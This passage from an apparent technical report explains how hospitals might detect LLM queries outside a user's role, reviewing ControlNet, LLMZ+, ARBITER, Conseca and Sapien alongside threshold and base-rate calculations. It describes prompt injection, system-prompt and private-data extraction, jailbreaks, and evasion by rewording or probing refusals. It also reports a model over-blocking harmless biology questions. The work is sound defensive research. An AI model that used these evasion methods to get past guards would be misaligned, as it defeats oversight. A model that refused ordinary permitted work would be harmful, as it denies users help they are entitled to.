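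For embeddings of 384 numbers, the matrix contains 73,920 different values, far too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred questions. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, use a simpler version that ignores how the numbers vary together:

d(q, c) = √(sum over j of (qⱼ − cⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + ε))

Here c is the centre of a cluster of questions, σⱼ is the standard deviation of the j-th number within the cluster, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one number has a standard deviation of 0.2 and another has 0.05. A question that differs from the centre by 0.2 in only one of these numbers is at a distance of 1 if it is the first number and 4 if it is the second.

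Xu and colleagues' system was built for chatbots that handle a fixed set of intents and should turn away everything else. It gives each intent two clusters because people word the same request in different ways, and the average of two separate clusters can fall in an empty space between them. Each cluster has a radius:

radius = average distance + λ × standard deviation of the distances

The distances are from the cluster's own questions to its centre, and a larger λ gives a larger radius. If the average is 1.25, the standard deviation is 0.66 and λ is 1, the radius is 1.91. The system accepts a question that falls inside at least one cluster, so it would accept the question at a distance of 1 and reject the one at 4.

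This is a one-class classifier, like the support vector machine in the Huawei study. The hospital could draw the clinicians' boundary from clinicians' questions alone, but it would still have to choose λ. Xu and colleagues chose it using some out-of-scope questions.

### The probability that a question belongs to each role

A role classifier compares the roles with one another. The one that Bertino and colleagues built for SQL multiplied a role's share of past queries, P(r), by a measure of how typical the new query q was of that role, p(q | r). Dividing this product by the sum for all the roles gives the probability that q came from role r:

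P(r | q) = P(r) × p(q | r) / (the sum of P(k) × p(q | k) over every role k)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the probability of the asker's own role. Suppose that clinicians, accountants and human-resources managers ask equally many questions, and a clinician asks these two:

| Question | Typical of clinicians | Typical of accountants | Typical of HR managers | Probability of "clinician" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
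| "Which drugs is PERSON_1 taking?" | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 96% |
| "How do I treat white spot in tropical fish?" | 0.00005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 96% |

The fish question is 10,000 times less typical of clinicians than the drug question, but it is even less typical of the other roles. The classifier's probabilities for the roles have to add up to 1, so clinicians get nearly all of the total. A distance score would flag the fish question because it lies far from everything clinicians ask.

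Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem in practice. They trained several systems on some of the intents in a dataset and treated the rest as out of scope. The table gives the F1 score for spotting out-of-scope questions in CLINC150, which has 150 intents from many areas of life, and Banking77, which has 77 from banking:

| Dataset | Share of intents known | Classifier whose probabilities add up to 1 | Separate probability for each intent | Xu and colleagues' boundaries |
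|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 25% | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Banking77 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Banking77 | 50% | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Banking77 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Separate probabilities can all be low at once, which probably explains much of their advantage over the ordinary classifier. The boundaries did best, but their scores fell as the share of known intents rose. Xu and colleagues attribute this to more overlap between known and unknown questions. Part of the fall may come from having fewer out-of-scope questions to find when more intents are known, which lowers F1 even if the error rates stay the same.

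A distance score has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't compare roles. Suppose a clinician asks, "What did PERSON_1's operation cost?" The question resembles both clinicians' questions about operations and accountants' questions about bills. If it falls inside the clinicians' boundary, it passes, even if it is far more typical of accountants. A role classifier might give accountants a probability of 70% and clinicians 30%, which is a reason to look at the question more closely.

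*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) found this kind of overlap in news articles. Its detector is trained only on in-scope texts and uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. When business news was in scope, the technology articles the detector was most likely to miss were mostly about earnings and markets. When technology news was in scope, the business articles it was most likely to miss were about things like software releases and phone networks.

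Overlap also affected their overall results, measured by AUROC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random out-of-scope text above a random in-scope one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect detector). With messages from online discussion groups in scope, the smaller of two models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 against film reviews and other unrelated texts. On CLINC150, where in-scope and out-of-scope questions look alike, it scored 0.74 and the larger model scored 0.84. Questions from two hospital roles would probably be more like those in CLINC150, because staff share patients and vocabulary.

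Because the two scores fail on different questions, a system can use both, as the Huawei researchers did for SQL. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for a commercial chatbot. A small classifier picks an intent, a separate score measures how unusual the question's embedding is, and a language model classifies the doubtful cases. In a test on real users' questions, with every question sent to the language model, it found 40% of the out-of-scope questions before it was trained for the task and 70% afterwards. About half of the questions it labelled out of scope were in scope. Sending it only the more doubtful questions gave a slightly better overall F1, 0.857 against 0.850, with fewer calls to the language model.

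### Similar wording and different permissions

"Show me my patient's record" and "Show me my neighbour's record" differ by one word, but a clinician normally has the right to see only the patient's record. *RedactionBench* (2026) draws on the theory of contextual integrity, according to which the same information can be harmless in one context and private in another. Embeddings mostly represent the subject of a text, so these two requests probably have similar embeddings because both are about somebody's medical record.

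A small word that negates a sentence can change its embedding less than harmless rewording does. Cao compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. In one model, the paraphrase had a similarity of 0.82 to the original and the negation had 0.94. The negation was also closer in seven of the other eight models tested. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar example, in which adding the words "very well" to a long sentence produced a similarity of 0.96 and negating it produced 0.98.

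No threshold can separate an acceptable question that scores 0.90 from an unacceptable one that scores 0.93, because any minimum that admits the first also admits the second. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. It adds that a better way of comparing embeddings can't recover a difference the embeddings have already lost. Such losses seem common in practice. According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), an earlier study called vCache found that the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap heavily.

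Removing names makes the problem worse. Suppose Mrs Larsen's doctor and her neighbour, who is a clinician on another ward, both ask for her record. Both requests become "Show me PERSON_1's record", so any score based only on the text will be the same for both. Before removing the name, the hospital could look up whether the patient is in the asker's care and replace the name with PATIENT_IN_CARE or OTHER_PERSON. That lookup is a permission check, so the hospital could also use it to refuse the neighbour's request outright.

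### One baseline per person, per role or for everyone

A baseline can describe one person, one role or the whole organisation. If the detector works as intended, these are the results to expect at the hospital:

| Event | Personal baseline | Role baseline | Shared baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician asks for the hospital's detailed income | Flagged | Flagged | Passes |
| A thief with a heart specialist's password asks about kidney patients | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
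| A heart specialist moves to the kidney ward and asks about patients there | Flagged | Passes | Passes |
| A clinician asks how to break into a wireless network | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

A shared baseline needs the least data for each person, but it can't flag a clinician who asks an accountant's question. A personal baseline can flag a thief, but it also produces a false positive when a specialist changes wards, and it requires the hospital to keep a detailed history of each employee's questions.

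*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* combines narrow and broad baselines. One detector learns what is new for each person or machine, while another learns a single model for each type of user or machine from hourly counts of activity. The hospital could combine personal and role scores for questions in a similar way:

combined score = (n × personal score + m × role score) / (n + m)

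Here n is the number of questions the person has asked so far, and m is a constant that sets how long the role dominates. With m at 100, the role score makes up 80% of the total after 25 questions and 25% after 300. A new employee would therefore start with the role's baseline and gradually acquire a personal one. (This is the same kind of averaging that Bertino and colleagues used for features that a role had rarely used.)

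### Inherited, overlapping and new roles

Some roles inherit the permissions of others. A head of department may be allowed to ask everything a clinician may ask, plus questions about budgets and staff. The simplest approach is to compare the head's questions with the baselines for both roles and accept a match with either. However, these baselines may cover permitted questions that the head doesn't normally ask. If the head hasn't treated patients for years, a thief with the head's password could ask clinical questions without being flagged.

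The same method works for someone with several unrelated roles, such as a clinician who also does research. The hospital can add the role classifier's probabilities for that person's roles. If a question gets 45% for "clinician" and 40% for "researcher", the total of 85% suggests that it is normal for this person, although neither figure is convincing alone. For a distance score, the hospital should keep a separate baseline for each role. If clinicians' questions point at around 10 degrees and researchers' at around 90, a pooled average points at 50 degrees, far from both roles' questions.

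Each extra role a person holds widens the range of questions they can ask without being flagged. The system could have people choose a role at the start of each session and compare their questions with only that role's baseline. A clinical question in a research session would then stand out, although choosing a role adds a step to people's work, and someone using a stolen account could choose one too.

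A new role has an entitlement but no history of questions. The hospital can write a list of allowed phrases, as WSO2's customers do, or copy suitable groups of questions from a similar role. It could also use a language model with a written description of each permitted task. Zaera and colleagues trained theirs with descriptions of the chatbot's intents and only five example questions for each, although the classifier used alongside it was trained on much more data. With any of these methods, the first list will reflect what managers expect people to ask, so until people have worked in the role for a while, it is safer to log unmatched questions than to block them.

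## How well have such detectors worked on language-model queries?

In published tests, detectors have caught nearly all the attacks that would look strange from any user, such as a demand for the assistant's hidden instructions. They have done worse with ordinary questions from people in the wrong role, and catching these is the main reason to keep a separate baseline for each role. The tests cover written descriptions of what users may ask and baselines learned from past questions.

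### ControlNet's activation zones

ControlNet, the firewall by Yao and colleagues that blocks the doctor's question about revenue, is a learned baseline. It compares activations, the model's internal numbers, rather than embeddings. For each past legitimate question from a client, which can be a person or a role, it stores the list of activations from one of the model's layers. Yao and colleagues call the region these lists occupy the client's "activation zone".

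The model processes each question together with its instructions and the retrieved documents, so the documents also affect the activations. This could help with a vague question like "How did we do last year?", which retrieves the accounts. However, the check comes after retrieval, when the accounts have already reached the model, so the firewall has to stop the answer.

The Activation Shift Index (ASI) measures how far a new question q lies from the client's stored questions q₁ to qₙ:

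ASI(q) = ‖f(q) − f(q₁)‖² + … + ‖f(q) − f(qₙ)‖²

Here f(q) is the list of activations for q, and ‖f(q) − f(q₁)‖ is the distance between that list and the one for the first stored question, q₁. ControlNet rejects q if this distance exceeds a threshold.

Suppose each list has only two numbers and the clinicians' stored questions are at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). A new question at (1, 0) is at a distance of 1 from each of them, so its ASI is 3. A question at (6, 5) has an ASI of 61 + 41 + 41 = 143. With a threshold of 20, ControlNet accepts the first and rejects the second. (Yao and colleagues describe the ASI as a mean, but their formula adds the squares without dividing. A sum grows with the number of stored questions, so a threshold that suits 200 of them would be far too strict for 2,000.)

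The ASI adds squared distances, so it depends only on how far the new question is from the average of the stored ones and has the same weakness as a pooled average. If the stored questions are at 0 and 10, an unfamiliar question at 5 has an ASI of 25 + 25 = 50. An exact repeat of the question at 0 has an ASI of 0 + 100 = 100, so the repeat looks more suspicious.

### Did ControlNet learn from attacks?

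Yao and colleagues present ControlNet as an allowlist, and they build the zones from legitimate questions alone. But the final decision comes from a decision tree, a program that sorts items by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "Is the ASI above 20?". An ordinary decision tree learns its tests from examples of every category it has to recognise, which here would mean both legitimate questions and attacks. Yao and colleagues don't say what they trained theirs on.

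If the tree did learn from attacks, ControlNet is partly a denylist, and its results may overstate how well it would catch a new kind of attack. This matters less for questions from the wrong role. A hospital already has plenty of examples of questions clinicians shouldn't ask, because its accountants and human-resources managers ask them every day. A tree that learned from those examples would be similar to the role classifiers that researchers built for SQL.

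### The tests and their results

Yao and colleagues tested ControlNet on three fairly small open models, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ordinary questions came from MS MARCO and HotpotQA, which cover general knowledge, and from FinQA, which covers finance. For access between roles, the researchers worked with local hospitals to build a dataset called MedicalSys. It has over 20,000 samples, about 5,000 for each of four roles. These are their examples, slightly shortened:

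| Role | Legitimate question | Question that belongs to another role |
|---|---|---|
| Medical practitioners | What is this patient's medical history? | What were the hospital's equipment spending and total revenue that day? |
| Financial accountants | How much did registration fees bring in last December? | How many pieces of equipment were repaired yesterday? |
| Logistics administrators | What equipment did internal medicine buy yesterday? | How many years of experience does this doctor have? |
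| Human-resources managers | What is the highest monthly salary for a surgical nurse? | What is this patient's chief complaint? |

Some permitted and forbidden queries are hard to tell apart by subject. For example, a logistics administrator is allowed to ask what equipment a department bought, but a practitioner is not allowed to ask what the hospital spent on equipment.

The researchers also tested four other attacks. In two of them, a user tries to obtain the system's instructions or private data such as home addresses. For the private data, they had a language model write 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten known types of attack. In the remaining two, someone plants a document that contains false information or that diverts the conversation. The ranges below cover every combination of model and dataset:

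| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the system's instructions | 0.950–0.985 | 0.949–0.985 |
| Obtaining private data | 0.984–0.996 | 0.990–0.996 |
| Asking questions that belong to another role | 0.909–0.915 | 0.670–0.723 |
| Planting false information | 0.915–0.997 | 0.858–0.997 |
| Planting text that diverts the conversation | 0.967–0.999 | 0.924–0.997 |

The most important test of keeping a separate record for each access level is whether it catches questions from users in the wrong role, because a single record shared by all levels could catch a request to reveal the system's instructions but not these questions. ControlNet was least accurate on this test.

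Yao and colleagues compared ControlNet with three existing defences against prompt injection, which means hiding instructions for the model in a text it reads. ControlNet had an AUROC of about 0.98, and the best of the other three had 0.87 to 0.90. The comparison didn't include a plain embedding score, so it isn't clear how much using the activations improves detection. This matters because a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, and would have to run every question through a second, open model to get them.

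### High AUROC with low accuracy

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks questions, and accuracy measures how often it is right at one threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes if its threshold is poorly chosen.

Suppose five legitimate questions have anomaly scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, and five attacks have scores of 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The attack has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of an attack and a legitimate question, so the AUROC is 0.92. If the detector flags scores above 2, it flags all five attacks but also three legitimate questions, for an accuracy of 70%. Raising the threshold to 4 doesn't change the AUROC, but the detector now flags all five attacks and only one legitimate question, for an accuracy of 90%.

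ControlNet's figures for the wrong role resemble the first case. As a rough guide, if attacks and legitimate questions were equally common and their scores followed two bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.91 would allow an accuracy of about 83%, well above the 67% to 72% that ControlNet achieved. Yao and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the similarity between the roles' material. This similarity would make the questions harder to rank, but a badly placed threshold probably accounts for some of the loss, and a hospital could correct the threshold with its own data.

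The accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the errors were mainly missed attacks or false positives, which is what a hospital would most want to know. Yao and colleagues don't report what share of the test questions were attacks. If three quarters of the questions belonged to other roles, a detector that flagged every question would be 75% accurate, which is better than ControlNet.

### More stored questions and reworded attacks

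Yao and colleagues varied the number of stored questions from 200 to 2,000 for each type of attack. AUROC rose steadily but only slightly, so a few hundred questions may be enough for a usable baseline for small roles. The small gain also suggests that a hospital can't expect to solve the problem of overlapping roles by storing more questions. The Huawei classifier for SQL depended much more on the amount of data.

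They then imitated an attacker who tries to avoid detection by replacing five words in each query with synonyms. The effect depended on the attack:

- **Obtaining private data:** AUROC fell by more than 0.1 in every experiment.
- **Obtaining the system's instructions:** AUROC changed by up to 0.05.
- **The other three attacks, including questions from the wrong role:** AUROC changed by less than 0.005, apart from one change of 0.04.

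Yao and colleagues attribute the large drop to the detector's sensitivity to particular words in the attack prompts, such as the names of system information. Another of their experiments, on attempts to obtain the system's instructions, fits this explanation. AUROC was 0.99 with first-layer activations and 0.94 with last-layer activations. Early layers stay closer to the original words, so a detector that uses them may react partly to vocabulary.

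Synonyms probably made little difference to how well the firewall caught questions from the wrong role, because they don't change the subject. A practitioner who asks about "income" instead of "revenue" is still asking about the accounts. A determined insider could try a stronger attack by seeing which questions the firewall refused and writing new ones that sound clinical, such as what a ward's treatments cost. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, and they acknowledge that ControlNet doesn't control access more finely than by topic.

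ControlNet can also respond to a flagged question without refusing it. An additional small network, trained for each client, adjusts the model's activations to steer it away from a harmful answer. This did little damage to answers to ordinary questions, lowering their F1 score by at most 0.02, but Yao and colleagues do not report how often it stops a leak.

### LLMZ+ and written scopes

A detector can use a written description of the allowed scope instead of stored questions. *LLMZ+* (Pawelek, Patel and colleagues, 2025) puts a second language model, the guard, between customers and a financial company's chatbot. The guard's instructions describe the chatbot's business. The guard checks whether it fully understands each incoming message, whether the message would be natural in a customer-service conversation, and whether it is relevant to that business. It also checks the chatbot's replies.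 For the hospital, the description might be "Clinicians use this assistant for questions about their patients' tests, diagnoses and treatment."

The guard scores each message's risk from 0 to 10, and the system blocks any message that scores at or above the threshold. In the real deployment, the system also alerts a human operator when it blocks a message, and the operator can review the message or join the conversation.

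Pawelek and colleagues tested the guard on a simple task, in which customers log in and confirm their balance. The legitimate messages came from real customers of similar chatbots. The attacks came from a public collection of jailbreaks. The results depended heavily on the size of the guard model:

| Guard | Result |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Best at thresholds of 6 to 7, with the first missed attack at 6 and too many at 9 and 10 |
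| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, and Llama 3.1, 405 billion | No false positives at thresholds of 1 to 5 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, with a limit on message length | No false positives or missed attacks at any threshold from 1 to 10 |

With the length limit, every attack scored 10 and every legitimate message scored 0. Most of the small guard's false positives were messages that contained a social security number, a date or an address, which customers have to provide to log in. The guard was supposed to rate only the risk of an attack, but it tended to react to the sensitivity of the data. Pawelek and colleagues suggest a simple filter to let such messages through.

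Zero errors is weaker evidence of a low error rate when the test is small. Pawelek and colleagues give a total of 71 messages in their graph captions, but they don't say how many were attacks, or whether there were 71 of each kind. If all 71 were attacks, a detector that misses a share p of attacks would have a (1 − p)⁷¹ chance of catching every one. That chance is still about 5% for a detector that misses 4% of attacks. If only 35 were attacks, a detector that misses about 8% would have the same chance. These figures apply only to attacks like those in the collection.

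The scoring method also makes missed attacks look rarer than they would be in use. The guard's score for a message can change from one run to the next, so the researchers ran the small guard ten times on each message and the larger ones three times, and kept the highest score. They wanted to capture the worst case, which this does for false positives, but for attacks it captures the best case. If a guard catches an attack 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three runs catches it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, but a company that runs the guard once would miss it 20% of the time.

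The length limit works because most jailbreaks are long. They may define a character for the model to play or explain a code for it to use. A clinician's request for the hospital's income takes one short sentence, so the limit wouldn't affect it. LLMZ+ also used one scope for all customers, so its results provide no evidence about differences between roles.

### Written scopes for separate roles

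*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) tested written scopes on questions from the wrong role. A language model reads a short description of every role and decides which roles could plausibly ask the question, without considering who asked it. The system blocks the question if the asker's role isn't among them. It also runs a similar check on the finished answer.

The test used the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, in which each class of character can cast only certain spells, because no suitable company data was available. The database held 603 spells, and a wizard wasn't supposed to learn about a cleric's spells. The system was supposed to block 261 of the 389 test questions.

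ARBITER had an accuracy of 85% with Qwen2.5-14B, the best of four models. Blocking every question would have scored 67%. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Lorenzo and colleagues report. The complete system missed about 9% of the forbidden questions and blocked about 28% of the permitted ones. When the system checked only the question, the same model missed 40% of the forbidden questions and blocked 25% of the permitted ones, and its accuracy of 65% was slightly worse than blocking everything. With only this check, the other three models missed between 15% and 23% of the forbidden questions but blocked between 32% and 52% of the permitted ones.

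These results suggest that the wording of a question often isn't enough to identify the role it belongs to, and that checking the answer helps. The game may be harder than a hospital because several classes share spells, but it is easier in that the models' training data included public sources on its rules. That data wouldn't include a particular hospital's unwritten customs about who may ask what.

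*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) also compares questions with roles. In one of its tests, a classifier based on Gemma 3, a small model from Google, was 88.5% accurate. It wrongly refused only 2.2% of permitted requests but wrongly granted 27.5% of forbidden ones. The second figure has a margin of 26 percentage points either way, so the classifier may wrongly grant very few forbidden requests or more than half of them.

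Filters in companies also miss more when questions are vague. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting systems that use retrieval, describes a filter for confidential company information. Its recall fell to 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about.

The same survey gives reasons to be cautious about all these results. Researchers almost always tested their own defences, and the survey rated only one of the 118 papers "low concern" for the independence of its evaluation. Only 16 papers considered an attacker who is an authorised user, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries. Yet 92% of the papers reported that their defence improved protection. The survey covers both ControlNet and ARBITER. No independent team seems to have published a replication of either, or of LLMZ+.

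### Policies for a single purpose

Roles are fairly broad. The scope for clinicians covers every patient, but a clinician writing a discharge letter needs only one patient's record. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes writing a new policy for each task. Its system, Conseca, protects AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other programs.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request, a description of the available programs, and some information that outsiders can't alter, such as the names of the user's folders. It writes rules for the task, with a reason for each. Ordinary code then checks every action against the rules. This code doesn't interpret language, so persuasive wording can't cause it to allow an exception.

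In one example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent emails from work. The rules let it send emails from Alice to addresses at work if the subject contains "urgent", and they forbid it to delete anything. The stated reason for the second rule is that the task doesn't involve deleting emails. Such reasons help people check a policy, but a rule can still be looser than its author intended. The first rule, for example, would allow an email with the subject "Not urgent".

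Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 office tasks under four conditions and repeated them five times:

| Policy | Average number of tasks completed | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed: no changes to any file or email | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested for inappropriate actions with an email that told the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The agent therefore completed almost as many tasks with Conseca as with the permissive policy, without leaking the messages. The test used only one trick and a small set of invented tasks, and Tsai and Bagdasarian call the results preliminary. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI now has a Conseca setting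 that is off by default, according to documentation on Mintlify.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same two researchers and others, shows how much a list of permitted programs can let through. In one example, an agent has to refund whoever sent the user money last week. The list has to include the program that sends money, so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Sapien's rules can refer to earlier steps, so they can limit the payment to a sender and an amount that the agent has just read in the account history. Even when an attacker completely controlled the agent, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks in one benchmark. In another benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, twice as many as lists of permitted programs did.

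Conseca and Sapien treat the user's request as trusted and protect the user from other people's text, so if a clinician asked for the hospital's income, either system could write a policy that allows it. To use this approach to guard against its own staff, the hospital would have to base the policy on something the asker doesn't control, such as their role, the ward's list of patients or a task that a manager has assigned.

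### Learned baselines and written scopes compared

A written scope is much quicker to set up than a learned baseline. The hospital can describe a role in a paragraph on the day it creates the role, and Lorenzo and colleagues' system applies any edit to the description immediately. A learned baseline needs at least a few hundred questions that people have already asked, and the hospital has to clean and review them first.

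The baseline takes less computation and time to run than the alternatives. ControlNet mostly reuses numbers that the model computes anyway, while a guard has to process every message, and the best results for LLMZ+ came from a guard with at least 70 billion parameters. Pawelek and colleagues suggest running the guard and the chatbot at the same time to reduce delay, but this takes twice the computing power and creates a small risk that the chatbot does something harmful before the guard has finished. Conseca adds a few seconds per task to write a policy, although it could store policies for common tasks.

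Written scopes make it easier to explain why a question was flagged, because a reviewer can compare the question with the description and see what is wrong. A reviewer can't tell the reason from an ASI of 143 alone, which Yao and colleagues list as a limitation. The hospital could partly make up for this by showing the reviewer the most similar stored questions.

Both approaches are allowlists, so both can catch new attacks, but their weaknesses differ. The guard has to process the attacker's message, so the attacker can try to word it in a way that makes the guard classify it as harmless. A distance score isn't vulnerable to arguments in the message, but rewording an attack can lower the score. The baseline also handles new legitimate work, such as a clinician's first budget, less well, whereas a manager can add such work to a written scope in advance.

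Where the organisation puts the written scope also matters. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), three models with an explicit list of permitted tools in their own instructions still chose forbidden ones in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of 200 tasks. Combining rules with examples seems to work better. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues trained a separate guard on actions that complied with or broke a written policy. Compared with only putting the policy in the agent's instructions, this cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and blocked fewer legitimate actions. A hospital could try training a similar guard on each role's description and questions from the baselines, using accountants' questions as examples of what clinicians shouldn't ask.

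## How strict should the detector be?

A detector should be stricter for roles where a missed attack would do more harm. But attacks are so rare among ordinary questions that a false positive rate of 1% can produce a hundred false alarms for every real one. Most roles therefore need a false positive rate of 0.1% or less for any response that interrupts people's work. Queries that are only slightly suspicious should get milder responses.

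### Moving the threshold

Three rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold:

false positive rate = legitimate queries flagged / all legitimate queries

detection rate = attacks flagged / all attacks

precision = attacks flagged / all queries flagged

(The detection rate is another name for recall.)

Lowering the threshold makes the detector stricter, so it catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate queries. A ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so reducing both missed attacks and false positives takes a better detector. AUROC, the area under the curve, covers even thresholds that flag half of all legitimate queries, which is partly why a detector like ControlNet can have a high AUROC but poor accuracy.

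Some attacks escape detection at any usable threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined prompt injection detectors and found real attacks with scores close to zero. The detectors reacted to harmful-looking content, so an injection hidden in harmless text barely raised the score. A threshold low enough to catch such an attack would flag nearly every query.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the assistant serves a large group of hospitals and receives 100,000 queries a day, 10 of which are attacks. A detector might perform like this at three thresholds:

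| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 70% | 0.1% | 7 | 100 | 6.5% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

At the low threshold, more than 99% of the alarms are false, although the detector is right about 99% of legitimate queries. There are nearly 10,000 legitimate queries for every attack, and 1% of 10,000 is 100. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. Bayes' theorem gives the precision directly:

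precision = a × D / (a × D + (1 − a) × F)

Here a is the share of queries that are attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. Because a is tiny, F affects precision far more than D does. At the low threshold, catching every attack would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of attacks would raise precision to 8%.

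Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to a small computer network with 100,000 events and two attacks a day. Even a detector that caught both attacks would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also repeats old advice to burglars to try an alarmed building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

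When Axelsson compared published tests with these requirements, some detectors of known attacks came close, but the anomaly detectors had far too many false positives. The evidence on anomaly detectors came from a single study, and today's detectors are much better. But when malicious queries are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that caught 98.3% of jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.997 and an accuracy of 98.4%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 1.6%. Among the hospitals' 100,000 queries, the classifier would raise about 1,600 false alarms and 10 true ones.

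A thief who sends many queries is easier to catch than one who sends a single query. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* therefore proposes policies that set how long to wait before acting on an alarm. Suppose thieves control 1 account in 10,000, and the detector flags 90% of a thief's queries and 1% of everyone else's. Each flag multiplies the odds of theft by 90. After one flag the probability of theft is only 0.9%, but after two in a row it is 45%. This calculation assumes that false positives are independent, but they aren't, because a doctor with an unusual job will repeatedly ask unusual questions. Waiting also gives a real thief more time to use the account.

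### The cost of each kind of error

The hospital should choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost = missed attacks × cost of a missed attack + false positives × cost of a false positive

For a single query, this means flagging it when the probability p that it is an attack satisfies:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a missed attack)

Suppose a false positive costs $5 in wasted time. A missed attack on the payroll role exposes salaries and bank details and costs $10,000. A missed attack on a public help desk, which mostly answers from published documents, costs $500. For every 100,000 queries with 10 attacks, the expected costs are:

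| Detector | Payroll role | Public help desk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Low threshold (90% detection, 1% false positives) | $15,000 | $5,500 |
| Medium threshold (70% detection, 0.1% false positives) | $30,500 | $2,000 |

The payroll role should use the low threshold and the help desk the medium one. The low threshold catches two more attacks than the medium one but adds 900 false positives, so it is better only if a missed attack is more than 450 times as bad as a false positive. A missed attack is 2,000 times as bad for payroll but only 100 times as bad for the help desk, where the low threshold is worse than having no detector at all. Under the rule for single queries, the detector should flag a payroll query if the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 2,000, and a help-desk query if it is above about 1 in 100.

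These estimates of harm are guesses, and so is the number of attacks, because unnoticed attacks can't be counted. A false positive does much more harm when the user is a doctor treating an emergency, and the harm grows with the number of alarms if reviewers start to ignore them.

Anthropic reasoned similarly when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company expected many false positives but chose to block them because misuse could be catastrophic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" led the system to switch to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it, which cut these switches by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says the new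 version still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused. If so, most of the improvement came from a better classifier, since raising the threshold alone would have let more of those requests through.

### Calibrating with legitimate queries

A hospital usually has many legitimate queries but few attacks to test with. A method called conformal calibration can set the threshold from legitimate queries alone. The hospital reserves some of them, called calibration queries, and leaves them out of the baseline, because a stored query would get an unrealistically low anomaly score. For each new query, software then computes a p-value:

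p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose n, the number of calibration queries, is 999. If four of them score at least as high as the new query, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If none do, p is 0.001.

If the new query is legitimate and comes from the same mix of queries as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. Flagging queries with a p-value of 0.001 or less therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 0.1% on average. Ties can only lower this rate. If only 10 in 100,000 queries are attacks, most queries with a p-value of 0.001 are still harmless, so the p-value is not the probability that a query is legitimate.

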